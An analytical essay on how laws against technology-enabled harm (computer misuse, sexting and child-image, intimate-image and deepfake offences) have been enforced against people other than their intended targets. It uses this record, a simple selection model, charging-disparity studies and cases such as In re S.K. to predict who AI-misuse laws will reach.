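# Who gets prosecuted under laws against technology-enabled harm, and what that predicts for laws on AI misuse

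## The laws, the people they were meant for, and how enforcement is counted

The UK Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990 to catch skilled hackers, but the typical person convicted under it has had little or no hacking skill. Other laws against technology-enabled harm have a similar history. Legislators picture a particular offender and write an offence broad enough to catch that person. Police and prosecutors then apply it to the cases that reach them, which may involve somebody different. Legislatures are now passing AI-misuse laws, which make a harmful use of an AI system an offence or raise the penalty when the offender used AI. Most of these laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record, so the best guide to who will be prosecuted under them is the decades-long record of the older laws.

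A legislature of several hundred people has no single intention, and a statute's words usually cover more than the speeches did. The most workable test of whom a law was meant for is the offender legislators described when they argued for it, but even this can mislead. Crawford and Jensen (2021), in *The Computer Misuse Act and the characteristics of convicted hackers*, concluded from the parliamentary debates that the Act was as much a public-relations statement as a tool for prosecution. If so, a low number of prosecutions is weaker evidence that the Act failed than it appears.

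### Five families of law

Child-pornography laws date from the late 1970s. Congress aimed the Protection of Children Against Sexual Exploitation Act of 1977 at a commercial trade, and until 1984 the federal ban on distribution covered only distribution for profit. Parliament passed the British *Protection of Children Act 1978* "to prevent the exploitation of children by making indecent photographs of them". Both legislatures had adults who exploit children in mind, but neither exempted the child in the picture. Hales (2018), in *A 'sexting' surge or a conceptual muddle?*, a paper for the British think tank the Police Foundation, points out that the 1978 Act dates from the era of film cameras and that in 2003 Parliament raised the age of a "child" under it from 16 to 18. A 17-year-old in England can therefore consent to sex but still commit an offence by taking an indecent photograph of themselves.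 Once teenagers had camera phones, those who sexted (sent sexual images of themselves by phone) fell under laws meant to protect them.

Computer-misuse laws make it an offence to use a computer without permission. Congress passed the first version of the main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in 1984 and gave it most of its modern form in 1986. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, traces it partly to *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a high-school student nearly starts a nuclear war by stumbling into a military computer. A 1984 House committee report cited the film. Congress also covered people who "exceed" their authorised access but did not define authorisation, and courts disagreed for years over how far this reached insiders who misuse access that an employer or public body gave them. When British MPs debated the Computer Misuse Act in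 1990, Emma Nicholson said that hackers "support a drug-based lifestyle" through hacking, and Dr Moonie, a psychiatrist, linked hacking to "a profound sexual inadequacy". Parliament did not include a research defence, which would have exempted people who test systems in good faith to find faults.

An intimate-image offence covers sharing, threatening to share or, in some places, making a sexual image of a person without consent. New Jersey's law, the earliest in the United States, dates from 2004. South Carolina became the last state to pass one in 2025, when Congress also created a federal offence in the Take It Down Act. The popular name, "revenge porn", describes the offender legislators first had in mind, a vengeful former partner. *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, Jones's study for the domestic-abuse charity Refuge, traces how the law developed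 in England and Wales. Parliament criminalised sharing with intent to cause distress in 2015 and threats to share in 2021. In 2023 it added a basic offence of sharing without consent and extended the law to digitally altered images. In 2025 it criminalised the creation of sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images or videos of a real person made or altered with AI.

Online-speech offences have older roots. Section 127 of the UK's Communications Act 2003, which covers grossly offensive and menacing messages, descends from a 1935 law that protected telephone operators from abusive callers. The Malicious Communications Act 1988 responded to poison-pen letters, and the Online Safety Act 2023 added offences of sending threats and knowingly false messages. In the United States, the First Amendment leaves less room for such laws. The main federal one, the cyberstalking statute, began in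 1996 as a law against stalkers who crossed state lines. Like the British laws, it was meant for people who tormented a particular victim, who are quite different from satirists or angry voters with social-media accounts.

AI-misuse laws overlap with all of these. In 2019 Virginia extended its intimate-image offence to fabricated images, and Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within thirty days of an election with intent to injure a candidate or sway the result. The Take It Down Act and the British offence of creating a sexual deepfake followed in 2025. *Child Pornography on the Internet*, a 2003 note by the Society for Computers and Law, explains that English law already covered "pseudo-photographs" of children, including images based on no real child. The offenders discussed in AI debates range from election manipulators to sexual predators. In January 2026 public anger turned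 to ordinary users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, who were generating undressed images of real people. Legislators who respond to that episode are unlikely to have only experts in mind.

### The path of a criminal case

A case starts when somebody reports an incident or police discover it. In England and Wales, police must record an offence if, on the balance of probabilities, a crime with a victim has taken place, even if they have no suspect. If they identify a suspect, they may arrest that person or arrange an interview without an arrest, and the case then moves to a decision on whether to charge. The Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, defines three terms in its rulebook, the *Code for Crown Prosecutors*. A suspect is someone being considered for formal proceedings, a defendant is someone who has been charged or summoned to appear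 in court, and an offender is someone who has admitted guilt or been found guilty by a court. Selection, meaning the steps from report to conviction, determines which people who commit offences become defendants.

English prosecutors apply a two-part test. The evidence must offer a realistic prospect of conviction, meaning that a court is more likely than not to convict, and a prosecution must be in the public interest. Prosecutorial discretion, the power to decide whether to charge a person and with which offence, is widest in the public-interest part. Prosecutors must give significant weight to the age of a suspect under 18, and the younger the suspect, the less likely a prosecution should be. A position of trust between suspect and victim counts in favour of prosecution. The test as written therefore discourages prosecuting teenagers and encourages prosecuting some insiders.

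Police make many of these decisions themselves. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Director's Guidance on Charging* (2020), officers may charge certain offences on their own authority and may drop any case in which the evidence falls short and further investigation would not help. They cannot drop a case on public-interest grounds if the evidence is sufficient and the charging decision belongs to a prosecutor. After charge, the defendant pleads guilty or goes to trial, where the court may convict only if it is sure of guilt. Prosecutors sometimes bring several overlapping charges for the same conduct, which lawyers call charge stacking. This lets them accept a guilty plea to one of the charges.

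Most cases end before any of that. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales* lists 22 ways police may close a recorded offence. Several amount to no further action, because police found no suspect, the evidence was too weak or the victim withdrew support. A caution is a formal warning for someone who admits the offence. Diversion means dealing with a suspect by warning, education or treatment instead of prosecution. Outcome 21, which the Home Office introduced in January 2016, lets police record a crime but take no formal action because it would not be in the public interest. Government guidance, *Youth Produced Sexual Imagery*, links this outcome to the aim of not over-criminalising children. These alternatives to prosecution risk net-widening, in which a milder offence or procedure draws in people who would otherwise have faced no formal action. Children who do go to court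 in England usually go to a youth court, which can convict them.

The United States prosecutes crime at two levels. US attorneys, whom the president appoints, prosecute federal offences and may decline cases that investigators bring them. State prosecutors, most of them locally elected, handle most crime under fifty separate criminal codes, so an act may be a felony in one state and a minor offence in the next. Minors mostly go to state juvenile courts, which find a child "delinquent" instead of convicting and can send serious cases to adult court. Federal prosecution of minors is rare. Few cases of any kind go to trial. According to LexBlog's summary of the official figures, about 89% of federal defendants whose cases ended in fiscal 2023 pleaded guilty, and courts convicted another 2% after a trial. State cases end without a conviction more often. *How Many Crimes Are Prosecuted in the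 United States*, published by Crime in America, reproduces older felony data from 75 large urban counties, where 66% of cases ended in conviction, 25% in dismissal and 9% in deferral or diversion.

### Three meanings of misdirected enforcement

Misdirected enforcement means using a law mainly against people other than its intended targets, or against the people it should protect. The term covers three situations that require different evidence.

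Prosecutors may charge people who do not resemble the offenders legislators had in mind. For example, a police employee who looks up a former girlfriend on a police database may be charged under a hacking law without being a hacker. Hutchings's *Police behaving badly* describes a British police analyst who warned a drug dealer that investigators had broken into a criminal messaging network, and two employees who searched police systems for the identity of a protected witness. Few people would want such conduct to go unpunished just because MPs in 1990 had other offenders in mind.

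The people a law was meant for may also escape charge. To show this, a researcher needs an estimate, from a source other than the courts, of how much offending occurs and who commits it. Such an estimate is far harder to get than a list of defendants.

Finally, police or prosecutors may use a law against the people it was meant to protect, as when a girl who photographs herself becomes a suspect under an Act against child exploitation. A single case shows that this happens, but not that it is common.

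One law can do all three. Suppose an adult abroad tricks a girl into sending a sexual picture, and a boy at her school forwards it. Police may charge the boy under a law aimed at pornographers, fail to identify the adult, and record the girl as a suspect. A narrower offence might spare both children, but it would not help police identify the adult.

### What each source of figures can show

Police counts are closest to the harm, but they miss whatever nobody reports, and the Office for National Statistics warns that changes in recording practice have affected their reliability. Hales gives an example from the Home Office's rules. If a 15-year-old boy asks a 14-year-old girl for an indecent picture and she sends it, police should record two crimes, one against each child. If the boy passed the picture to five friends and each of them passed it to five more, strict counting could produce 33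 crimes. The rules leave each force to decide whom to record as a victim or suspect. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *NPCC Recording of Child Self-Generated Indecent Imagery Guidance* (2024) explains that, under national guidance issued since, forces should record the children as "person involved" in cases with no coercion or imbalance of power. The number of child suspects should therefore fall even if teenagers' behaviour stays the same.

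The charge rate is the share of recorded offences that end in a charge or summons, so it does not show how many people were charged. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports that 12.6% of charges for offences with a direct victim were for a different offence from the one on record, and the central data do not identify which. A complaint under a new deepfake law could therefore end in a harassment charge and still raise the deepfake charge rate. The latest year's charge rate also tends to rise later, as slow investigations finish. Computer-misuse outcomes are missing from the bulletin because the police were moving to a new reporting system.

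According to the Ministry of Justice's *Technical Guide to Criminal Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the English court database records a defendant's age, gender and ethnicity, but not their occupation, their relationship with the victim, or whether the offence took place online. Those missing facts would settle many questions about misdirected enforcement. Most tables also count each defendant once, under the principal offence, which is normally the one that drew the heaviest sentence. A man sentenced for assault and for sharing a former partner's pictures may therefore appear only under assault, although the ministry publishes a separate tool that counts every offence. New offences take time to appear in the data, and cautions appear sooner than convictions, so the early figures for any AI-misuse law will make it look milder than it is.

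Sentencing files, such as those the US Sentencing Commission publishes on federal offenders, give more detail about the person and the conduct. But they cover only people who were convicted, and the federal files contain no state cases.

Freedom-of-information requests can provide data that official tables omit, but with gaps. Refuge asked all 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales about intimate-image offences. Twenty-seven replied in time, 25 of them with outcomes, and only eight could give charging outcomes for threats. The missing forces include the Metropolitan Police, the country's largest.

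Databases built from press reports are often the only place to learn that a defendant was a police officer or a sacked IT worker. Hutchings compiles the Cambridge Computer Crime Database from news stories and police media releases. Crawford and Jensen used a similar list and court documents, and covered fewer than half of the people in official conviction figures. Journalists choose striking cases, police press offices choose what to announce, and employers choose whether to call the police. In *Inside out*, Hutchings and Collier (2019) thought the large number of police staff among workplace offenders probably reflected which organisations pursue criminal action against insiders. These databases are therefore good evidence of what kinds of people face charges, but not of what kinds offend.

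Arrest, charge and conviction figures measure different things, and treating them as interchangeable can produce nonsense. The Open Rights Group's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* lists ten people proceeded against under the Act in 2010 and eighteen found guilty, a "conviction ratio" of 180%, because a case may start in one year and end in another. An early parliamentary answer in Hansard, *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, lists seven prosecutions and ten convictions for 1992, some of which began as prosecutions for other offences.

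Comparisons between countries are even easier to get wrong. US attorneys prosecuted 61% of suspects in matters concluded in fiscal 2023, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Justice Statistics, 2023* (2025), while police in England and Wales had secured a charge or summons in 7.3% of the offences with a direct victim that they recorded in the year to March 2026. The American figure covers only suspects whom investigators had already identified, and the underlying file leaves out those whose cases prosecutors declined at once, according to the Bureau's *Federal Justice Statistics Program*. The figure for England and Wales covers all recorded offences with a direct victim, including the 40.9% that police closed without identifying a suspect.

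## Why the people charged differ from the people who offend

Police close cases without identifying a suspect more often for some kinds of offence than for others. A woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her can usually give police his name and address, while a man who loses his savings to an anonymous account abroad can give them only a username. Former partners will therefore appear in court more often than anonymous strangers, even if strangers commit most of the offences and police and prosecutors treat both groups alike.

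### A model of selection

Suppose offenders fall into groups, such as people the victim knows and strangers. Six quantities describe each group *g*:

- $N_g$ is the number of offences the group commits.
- $r_g$ is the chance that somebody reports an offence to the police.
- $i_g$ is the chance that police then identify the offender.
- $w_g$ is the chance that the offender is within reach of the court, meaning that the authorities can bring them before it.
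- $c_g$ is the chance that prosecutors charge them.
- $v_g$ is the chance that the court convicts them.

Each chance applies only to cases that got through the step before. The group's share of the people convicted, $S_g$, is its own product divided by the sum of the products for every group *h*:

$$S_g = \frac{N_g\, r_g\, i_g\, w_g\, c_g\, v_g}{\sum_h N_h\, r_h\, i_h\, w_h\, c_h\, v_h}$$

Leaving out $v$ gives the group's share of everyone charged.

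In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, people commit 1,000 offences in a year, 200 against victims who know them and 800 against strangers. Victims report 30% of the offences in both groups, so police hear of 60 by offenders the victim knows and 240 by strangers. Police identify the offender in 90% of the first group and 5% of the second, which leaves 54 known offenders and 12 strangers. Courts can reach all 54 known offenders but only 40% of the strangers, or 4.8 on average. Prosecutors charge 20% of the remaining people in each group, or about 10.8 known offenders and 0.96 strangers. Offenders known to their victims therefore commit 20% of the offences but make up about 92% of the defendants.

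The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Known people charged | Strangers charged | Known people's share of defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 0.96 | 92% |
| Victims report half as many offences by people they know (15%) | 5.4 | 0.96 | 85% |
| Every identified stranger is within reach of the court | 10.8 | 2.4 | 82% |
| Victims report every offence by a stranger | 10.8 | 3.2 | 77% |
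| Prosecutors charge every identified stranger within reach | 10.8 | 4.8 | 69% |
| Police identify strangers as often as known people (90%) | 10.8 | 17.3 | 38% |

Identification is the only step that could improve enough to make strangers the majority of defendants. Because the formula multiplies the chances together, doubling the strangers' chance at any one step raises their share of defendants from 8% to 15%. But some steps have more room for improvement than others. Prosecutors who charge 20% of cases can charge at most five times as many, while police who identify 5% of strangers could in principle identify twenty times as many.

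Widening an offence or lengthening its sentence does not help police identify anyone. If the legislature widens the offence to include 200 minor acts by people the victim knows, and police and prosecutors handle them like the rest, charges against this group double to 21.6 while charges against strangers stay at 0.96. The group's share of all charges rises to 96%, even if nobody intends it.

The model is crude. It counts offences, but one stranger may commit hundreds of them, so a single arrest could stop much of the harm while adding only one defendant. The chance of being identified also varies within each group. A police force can often identify an employee who misuses its database from the access log, while a classmate using a fake account may stay hidden. Offenders who are identified may still avoid prosecution, for instance when a victim withdraws support for the case.

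In principle, a researcher could estimate how many offences a group committed by dividing the number of people charged in that group by the product of its chances. In the example, 0.96 charged strangers divided by 0.0012 (the product of 30%, 5%, 40% and 20%) gives 800 offences. But if the researcher thought that police identified 2.5% of strangers when the true figure was 5%, the answer would be 1,600. Estimates of hidden offending are fragile because they depend on the identification rate, which is the smallest and least certain number in the formula.

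### How prosecutors choose

The prosecutors in the example charge former partners and strangers at the same rate, which real prosecutors are unlikely to do. The evidence against a former partner may include a phone full of messages, a victim who recognises the account, and a motive. To convict a stranger, the prosecutor may need records from a foreign company and an expert who can tie a device to a person. A careful prosecutor who considers only whether a conviction is likely will therefore charge a smaller share of strangers.

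The public-interest test comes afterwards and seems to matter less. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) commissioned interviews with 39 of its prosecutors. *Disproportionality* (2024), the CPS's summary of its research on racial disparity, reports that they mostly described a linear process centred on the evidence, and that some treated the public-interest stage as secondary. This matters most for children and people who commit minor offences, because the public-interest test is most likely to spare them.

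Prosecutors also have to choose between cases because their staff is limited. In *The Federal Prosecutor*, an address to the country's US attorneys, Attorney General Jackson (1940) said that even ten times the Justice Department's staff could not pursue every probable violation of federal law, so prosecutors had to pick the cases with the most flagrant offence, the greatest public harm and the most certain proof. In technology cases these criteria often point to different people. For example, the organiser of an online fraud does the most harm, but the proof is most certain against the local man who lent the organiser a bank account.

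Easy cases also raise an office's conviction rate, which is useful when the office has to justify its budget. Ten quick convictions of careless local offenders look better on paper than one failed attempt to extradite a skilled offender. Jackson thought that a prosecutor who risked a reputation for fairness to build up "statistics of success" had a perverted sense of values.

Plea bargaining makes easy cases even less work, particularly where statutes overlap. A US federal prosecutor with a fraud case may be able to charge mail fraud, wire fraud and computer fraud for the same scheme. Even if each offence carries a modest sentence, charging them together lets the prosecutor threaten a much heavier one, perhaps heavier than the prosecutor thinks the conduct deserves, to obtain a guilty plea. The charge left after the bargain also determines whether the defendant is recorded as a fraudster,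 a hacker or an identity thief.

Publicity also affects who gets charged. After a scandal, victims report more offences of that type, police spend more time on them, and prosecutors find it harder to decline the cases. Elected American prosecutors have a reason to take cases that local voters have heard of. English prosecutors are not elected, but the press and ministers scrutinise their work.

### Jackson's warning and Stuntz's explanation

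Jackson worried most about prosecutors' power to choose defendants, which comes with the power to choose cases. He said the law books contained so many offences that a prosecutor had a fair chance of finding at least a technical violation by almost anyone. He feared that prosecutors would pick a person they disliked, or an unpopular group, and then look for an offence, "rather than pick cases that need to be prosecuted". Jackson expected this to happen most in times of fear, and he singled out accusations of "subversive activity" because that term, unlike murder or larceny, had no definite standard.

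This differs from the problem in the worked example, where no prosecutor singles anyone out. Jackson's criteria for choosing cases include certainty of proof, so a prosecutor who followed all of his advice could still charge mostly people whom victims can name. A list of defendants who look nothing like the law's intended targets is therefore poor evidence of malice.

Jackson relied on the prosecutor's character, on "a sensitiveness to fair play and sportsmanship". Some prosecutors still agree. The Jackson List's *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even Today* (2026) recommends an essay by Hagan Scotten, a federal prosecutor in New York for ten years, who argues that following Jackson's speech does more than the Justice Department's rules to produce lawyers who do right.

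Stuntz (2001), in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, looked for the cause in incentives. He argued that criminal codes mainly empower prosecutors, whom he called the system's "real lawmakers", although lawyers usually assume that the codes decide who goes to prison. He wrote that anyone who read the codes to learn what conduct leads to prison would be "seriously misled".

Stuntz argues that criminal law tends to grow because both legislators and prosecutors benefit from broad offences. Voters reward legislators for acting against a crime that is in the news. A broad new offence has few drawbacks for legislators, who do not have to fund full enforcement and can expect prosecutors to leave the silly cases alone. Prosecutors gain because broad and overlapping offences are easier to prove and give them more leverage in plea bargaining. Legislators who want convictions have a reason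 to grant prosecutors' requests, such as dropping a requirement to prove tangible harm that has made convictions difficult. The people who might lose from a broad offence are scattered, mostly do not know they might, and have little influence over the bill. Courts might resist, but they have limited power to narrow what a legislature has clearly enacted.

Stuntz's argument fits technology offences well, since legislators usually write them after a scandal and before anyone knows how people will use the technology. But it predicts the growth of criminal law better than its contraction, and many American states have decriminalised the possession of small amounts of marijuana. The argument seems strongest where the people at risk of prosecution have no organised group to lobby for them, which is true of most teenagers and most people who send angry messages.

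There are good reasons for discretion. Jackson observed that a police force that strictly enforced the traffic laws would arrest half the driving population on any given morning. Any offence that covers a new harm will also cover trivial examples of it, and somebody has to let those go. A legislature cannot list in advance every way of misusing a new technology, so a narrow offence may leave victims with no remedy when offenders change their methods. Broad offences also help prosecutors convict serious criminals whose main crimes they cannot prove. In 1931, federal prosecutors convicted the gangster Al Capone of tax offences rather than the violence that made him notorious.

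In the worked example, a law broad enough for prosecutors to charge every identified stranger within reach would produce 4.8 charges against strangers instead of 0.96, a real gain for their victims. It would not lead to charges against the 228 reported strangers whom police never identified. Whether such a law spares minor offenders depends on how often prosecutors use their power to drop provable cases, and the CPS interviews suggest that some treat that decision as an afterthought. Even a suspect whom the prosecutor spares may already have been through an arrest, a search and months of waiting.

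Courts offer little protection against a prosecutor's bad choice of whom to charge. In the United States, defendants may claim selective prosecution, meaning that the state enforced the law against them because of a characteristic such as race. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) notes that the Supreme Court has upheld such a claim only once, in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* in 1886. Since the Court's 1996 decision in *Armstrong*, defendants have had to show that prosecutors did not prosecute similar people of another race before they can obtain the government's files, even though the proof would usually be in those files.

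### Studies of disparity in charging

Researchers have tested for unequal charging mostly by race, and mostly for ordinary crime. The results differ, partly because the studies ask different questions.

The best-known evidence of disparity is about which charges prosecutors choose. *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Starr and Rehavi, 2014) linked US federal records for 36,659 people from arrest to sentence. The arrest offence and criminal history explained most of the large raw gap between Black and white sentences. Black defendants still received sentences almost 10% longer than comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes, and prosecutors' initial charging decisions accounted for most of this remaining gap. The main cause was charges with a mandatory minimum, a sentence below which the judge normally may not go. The odds that a Black arrestee would face such a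 charge were 1.75 times those of a similar white arrestee. If the white arrestee's chance were 10%, the Black arrestee's would be about 16%.

Studies of whether prosecutors file charges have often found little or no racial difference. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, examined 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black arrestees and 50% of the white ones. After adjustment for the alleged offence, criminal history and other case features, the rate for Black arrestees was 0.8 percentage points lower than for white arrestees (95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher). Men were 2.5 percentage points more likely than similar women to be charged.

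Chohlas-Wood and colleagues hid race from prosecutors at a large district attorney's office, using software that removed names, physical descriptions, places and explicit mentions of race from police reports. Prosecutors made a provisional decision on the redacted report, then a final decision after seeing the whole file. They charged 57% of the roughly 400 cases with a redacted review and 52% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. For Black suspects, the rates were 52% with redaction and 56% without.

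The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of unequal treatment in that office to begin with. The study is too small to settle the matter, since the confidence interval for the effect of redaction runs from a 40% fall in the odds of a charge to a 40% rise. Assignment was also not fully random, because supervisors could reassign cases. In one of the adjusted models, Black suspects whose files prosecutors read unredacted had 1.2 times white suspects' odds of being charged, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.5, which is compatible with no bias and with a substantial one. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Robertson and others gave prosecutors invented cases, varied the suspect's race at random and found no racial bias, and a study by MacDonald and Raphael that found little in San Francisco.

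The largest recent figures come from England and Wales, where researchers at the University of Leeds analysed about 195,000 Crown Prosecution Service decisions from 2018 to 2021. White British suspects had the lowest charge rate, 69.6%, and suspects of mixed white and Black heritage had the highest, 81.3%. After adjustment for age, sex and type of crime, the odds of a charge were more than twice as high for mixed-heritage suspects as for white British suspects. The gap was small for robbery and public disorder and large for burglary, violence and homicide. Suspects aged 14 to 24 and 60 to 79 had higher odds of a charge than the reference group, and children aged 10 to 13 had the lowest rate. Sex made no difference after adjustment.

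The Leeds data did not include suspects' previous convictions or social background, so the CPS drew a further 400 case files, half from white British suspects and half from mixed-ethnicity suspects. It found no difference between the groups in previous convictions, severity of offence or deprivation of the home area. White British suspects were older, by four years among those charged and seven among the rest, and among those charged they more often expected to plead guilty (39.3% against 16.7%). Linguists at Aston University found that police and prosecutors described mixed-ethnicity suspects in terms that suggested more blame, with more physical action and less speech. A sample of 400 files may be too small to detect a modest difference, and because the researchers chose equal numbers of charged and uncharged cases, it cannot show how much any one factor raised the chance of a charge. Still,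 the findings make the most obvious innocent explanations less likely. *CPS sets out action plan to tackle racial disproportionality in charging decisions* (Jacques, 2024) reported that, in response, the service would change its Code and set up a joint board with police chiefs.

There is less evidence on class. The CPS file review compared how deprived suspects in two ethnic groups were, not whether prosecutors treated poor and rich suspects differently. It also measured deprivation by the suspect's neighbourhood rather than income.

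The evidence on bias in charging is mixed, as Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) say in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. It is enough to show that charging is neither always neutral nor always biased. For technology offences, the differences these studies found are small compared with the gap in how often police identify known offenders and strangers. They matter more between people whom police are equally likely to identify, such as two teenagers in the same school.

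### Telling biased selection from real differences in offending

A group may be over-represented among defendants because its members offend more, because officials treat them more harshly, or because their offences are easier to detect. A list of defendants is not enough to tell which explanation applies.

Comparing defendants with the general population does little to show whether they are typical of offenders. *Not as Simple as It Looked* (2024), a study of arrest practices, reviews why researchers struggle to find a baseline. Police concentrate on places with more recorded crime, which are often poor neighbourhoods where many Black people live, so officers meet more Black people there regardless of how those people behave. The right baseline for a deepfake offence would be the people who make unlawful deepfakes, but nobody has a register of them.

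Researchers can do better by examining one decision at a time. Gaebler and colleagues define bias in charging as

$$E[\,Y(b) - Y(w) \mid M = 1\,]$$

Here $M = 1$ means that police arrested the person. $Y(b)$ is the prosecutor's decision (1 for a charge, 0 for none) if the prosecutor perceives the person as Black, $Y(w)$ is the decision if the prosecutor perceives the same person as white, and $E$ is the average over everyone arrested. Nobody can observe both decisions for one person, so researchers compare charge rates among Black and white arrestees whose files are otherwise alike. This works if the researchers have everything relevant that the prosecutor saw and there are both Black and white arrestees for each type of case. It works even if the arrests were biased, because it measures only what happened after them.

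Estimates of bias in charging can be wrong if researchers don't have the arrest reports. In a simulation by Gaebler and colleagues, police arrest Black people on weaker grounds, so the Black arrestees are less likely to have committed a crime, and a fair prosecutor would charge a smaller share of them. When the researchers left the arrest reports out of their analysis, they underestimated the prosecutors' bias every time. Equal charge rates may therefore conceal unequal treatment if the cases against one group were weaker to begin with, and even unbiased charging doesn't correct biased arrests.

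Hiding race from the decision-maker avoids some of these difficulties. California now requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision on a redacted report. Walia and colleagues found that offices used their software on at least 119,030 cases in 2025, but that the state's rules leave clues to race, such as locations, in the redacted reports. Because the mandate applies to every prosecutor in the state, its effect is hard to measure without a comparison group. Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?* describes a randomised trial, with up to a dozen offices in California, Missouri and Washington, that could provide one.

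None of these methods can find an offender whom police never identified. That takes evidence from outside the courts, such as surveys of what people have done or suffered, platform records of who made or shared the material, or the customer list of an illegal service whose servers police have seized. A seized list is especially useful because it does not depend on which victims complained. If the customers are mostly adults in distant countries while past defendants were mostly local teenagers, detection explains much of the difference between the people charged and the people who offend. If the customers are also mostly local teenagers, the defendants were a fair sample and the legislature misjudged who would offend.

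## Sexting laws: when minors are charged

In many places, a sixteen-year-old who sends a sexual picture of herself to a classmate has distributed child pornography, just as an adult who trades sexual pictures of children has. She is easier to identify because her number is on the classmate's phone, while police often have to trace the adult through anonymous accounts.

### How a teenager's own picture became child pornography

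The law covers minors' sexts because it sets the age limit at 18, makes no exception for the person in the picture, and includes offences that require neither abuse nor a sale. Legislators added these features at different times, mostly to make it easier to convict adults.

*In re S.K.* (Getty, 2019), the leading Maryland judgment on sexting, traces the state's statute back to 1978, the year after Congress passed the federal law. The original offence was using children under 16 to produce obscene material, and a witness hoped it would catch people who sold such material for profit. In 1985 the legislature added distribution and, to make convictions easier, dropped the requirement that the distributed image be obscene. In 1989 it raised the age limit from 16 to 18, which a delegate said would "send a message to people who would exploit minors". But the age of consent stayed at 16, which left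 Maryland with the same mismatch as England. A sixteen-year-old in Maryland could lawfully have sex but would commit a felony by sending a friend a video of it.

Each change had sound reasons behind it. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban the distribution of sexual images of minors even if the images were not legally obscene. It reasoned that the images are a permanent record of the child's abuse, that circulating them adds to the harm, and that punishing sellers may be the only practical way to eliminate the market. In 1990 the Court also let states punish people for possessing such images at home. These arguments assume that an adult made the image by abusing a child and that strangers will pay for it. Neither is true of most pictures that teenagers send each other, although a picture sent to one person may still reach an adult collector.

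The possession offence also puts the recipient at risk. Getty describes a Colorado boy, T.B., who exchanged nude pictures with two girls during the 2012–13 school year. Police found the girls' pictures on his phone when they arrested him on an unrelated sexual-assault charge, and a juvenile court found him delinquent for sexual exploitation of a child. Colorado's Supreme Court upheld the finding in 2019, which left him subject to registration as a sex offender. The state had reduced such consensual exchanges to a civil infraction in 2017, but the change came too late to apply to him.

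### In re S.K.

In October 2016 a sixteen-year-old girl in Charles County, Maryland, whom the courts call S.K., sent her two best friends a one-minute video of herself in a consensual sex act. The friends were a sixteen-year-old girl and a seventeen-year-old boy, and the three had a group chat where they tried to outdo one another with silly pictures. In December S.K. and the boy fell out, and he persuaded the other girl to go with him to the police officer stationed at their school. He testified that he was worried about S.K. and wanted her to get help. The other girl testified that he had bragged that S.K. would go to jail, and that he had spread the video around the school, which he denied.

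The officer read S.K. her rights but did not tell her she was a suspect. She cried, assumed he had come to stop the video from spreading, and wrote a statement admitting she had sent it to her two friends. The local prosecutor charged her in juvenile court with filming a minor in sexual conduct, distributing child pornography and displaying an obscene item to a minor. The judge dismissed the filming charge because there was no evidence she had held the camera, and found against her on the other two. Prosecutors had not charged either of her friends by the time of the hearing.

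The court put S.K. on electronic monitoring for about three weeks and on supervised probation, with weekly drug tests and an anger-management class. It did not order her to register as a sex offender. An adult convicted of the same distribution offence for the first time faces up to ten years in prison and must register.

S.K. appealed, arguing that under the statute the "person" who commits the offence and the "minor" in the picture must be different people. Maryland's highest court rejected this six to one. Getty wrote for the majority that state law defines a minor as an individual under 18 and a person as an individual of any age, so every minor is also a person. S.K. also argued that a minor is "engaged as a subject" in sexual conduct only when under someone else's control. The majority thought that reading would create a serious loophole. In a case about foreign pornography, prosecutors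 might have to prove that an unidentified child was below the age of consent in the country where the video was made. Because the judges found the wording clear, they refused to add an exception the legislature had not written. They accepted that there might be "compelling policy reasons" to treat sexting differently and urged legislators to consider it.

Judge Hotten dissented. The statute opens with "A person may not" and then lists prohibited acts. The state had conceded that in the first of these, causing a minor to take part in producing obscene material, the person and the minor could not be the same individual. Hotten argued that "person" could not change its meaning further down the list. Hotten also argued that legislators had spoken throughout the statute's history about people who exploit children, and nobody had exploited S.K. The dissent criticised the prosecutor's decision to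 charge a girl who was visibly distressed that a private video had spread. According to her mother, S.K. had missed all of December at school.

The majority's reading of the distribution offence is the more natural one if the words are read alone, because "distribute any matter that depicts a minor" does not limit who the distributor can be. But the majority was less literal about the obscenity charge. That offence covered a list of items, including videotapes, computer discs and "film", but not digital files sent by phone, so a lower court had cleared S.K. of it. The majority restored the finding against her, reasoning that legislators had meant to close technological loopholes and that "film" could therefore include a phone video. It did not rely on legislative purpose in the same way for the distribution offence, where the legislature's concern with exploiters would have narrowed the law.

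### State v. Gray

Washington's Supreme Court had ruled the same way two years earlier, on less sympathetic facts, in *State of Washington v. Eric D. Gray* (2017). A seventeen-year-old boy had spent a year making harassing phone calls to a 22-year-old woman who used to work for his mother, then sent her an unsolicited picture of his genitals. He had a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome and was already on the sex-offender register because of an earlier case.

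Prosecutors charged Gray with telephone harassment and with dealing in depictions of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The minor was Gray himself. After the court found him guilty on the second charge, prosecutors agreed to drop the first. He received 30 days' confinement and 150 hours of community service, and had to register again as a sex offender. Few people would object to prosecuting Gray for harassing the woman, but prosecutors dropped that charge and kept one that would not have applied to an adult who sent her the same kind of picture of himself.

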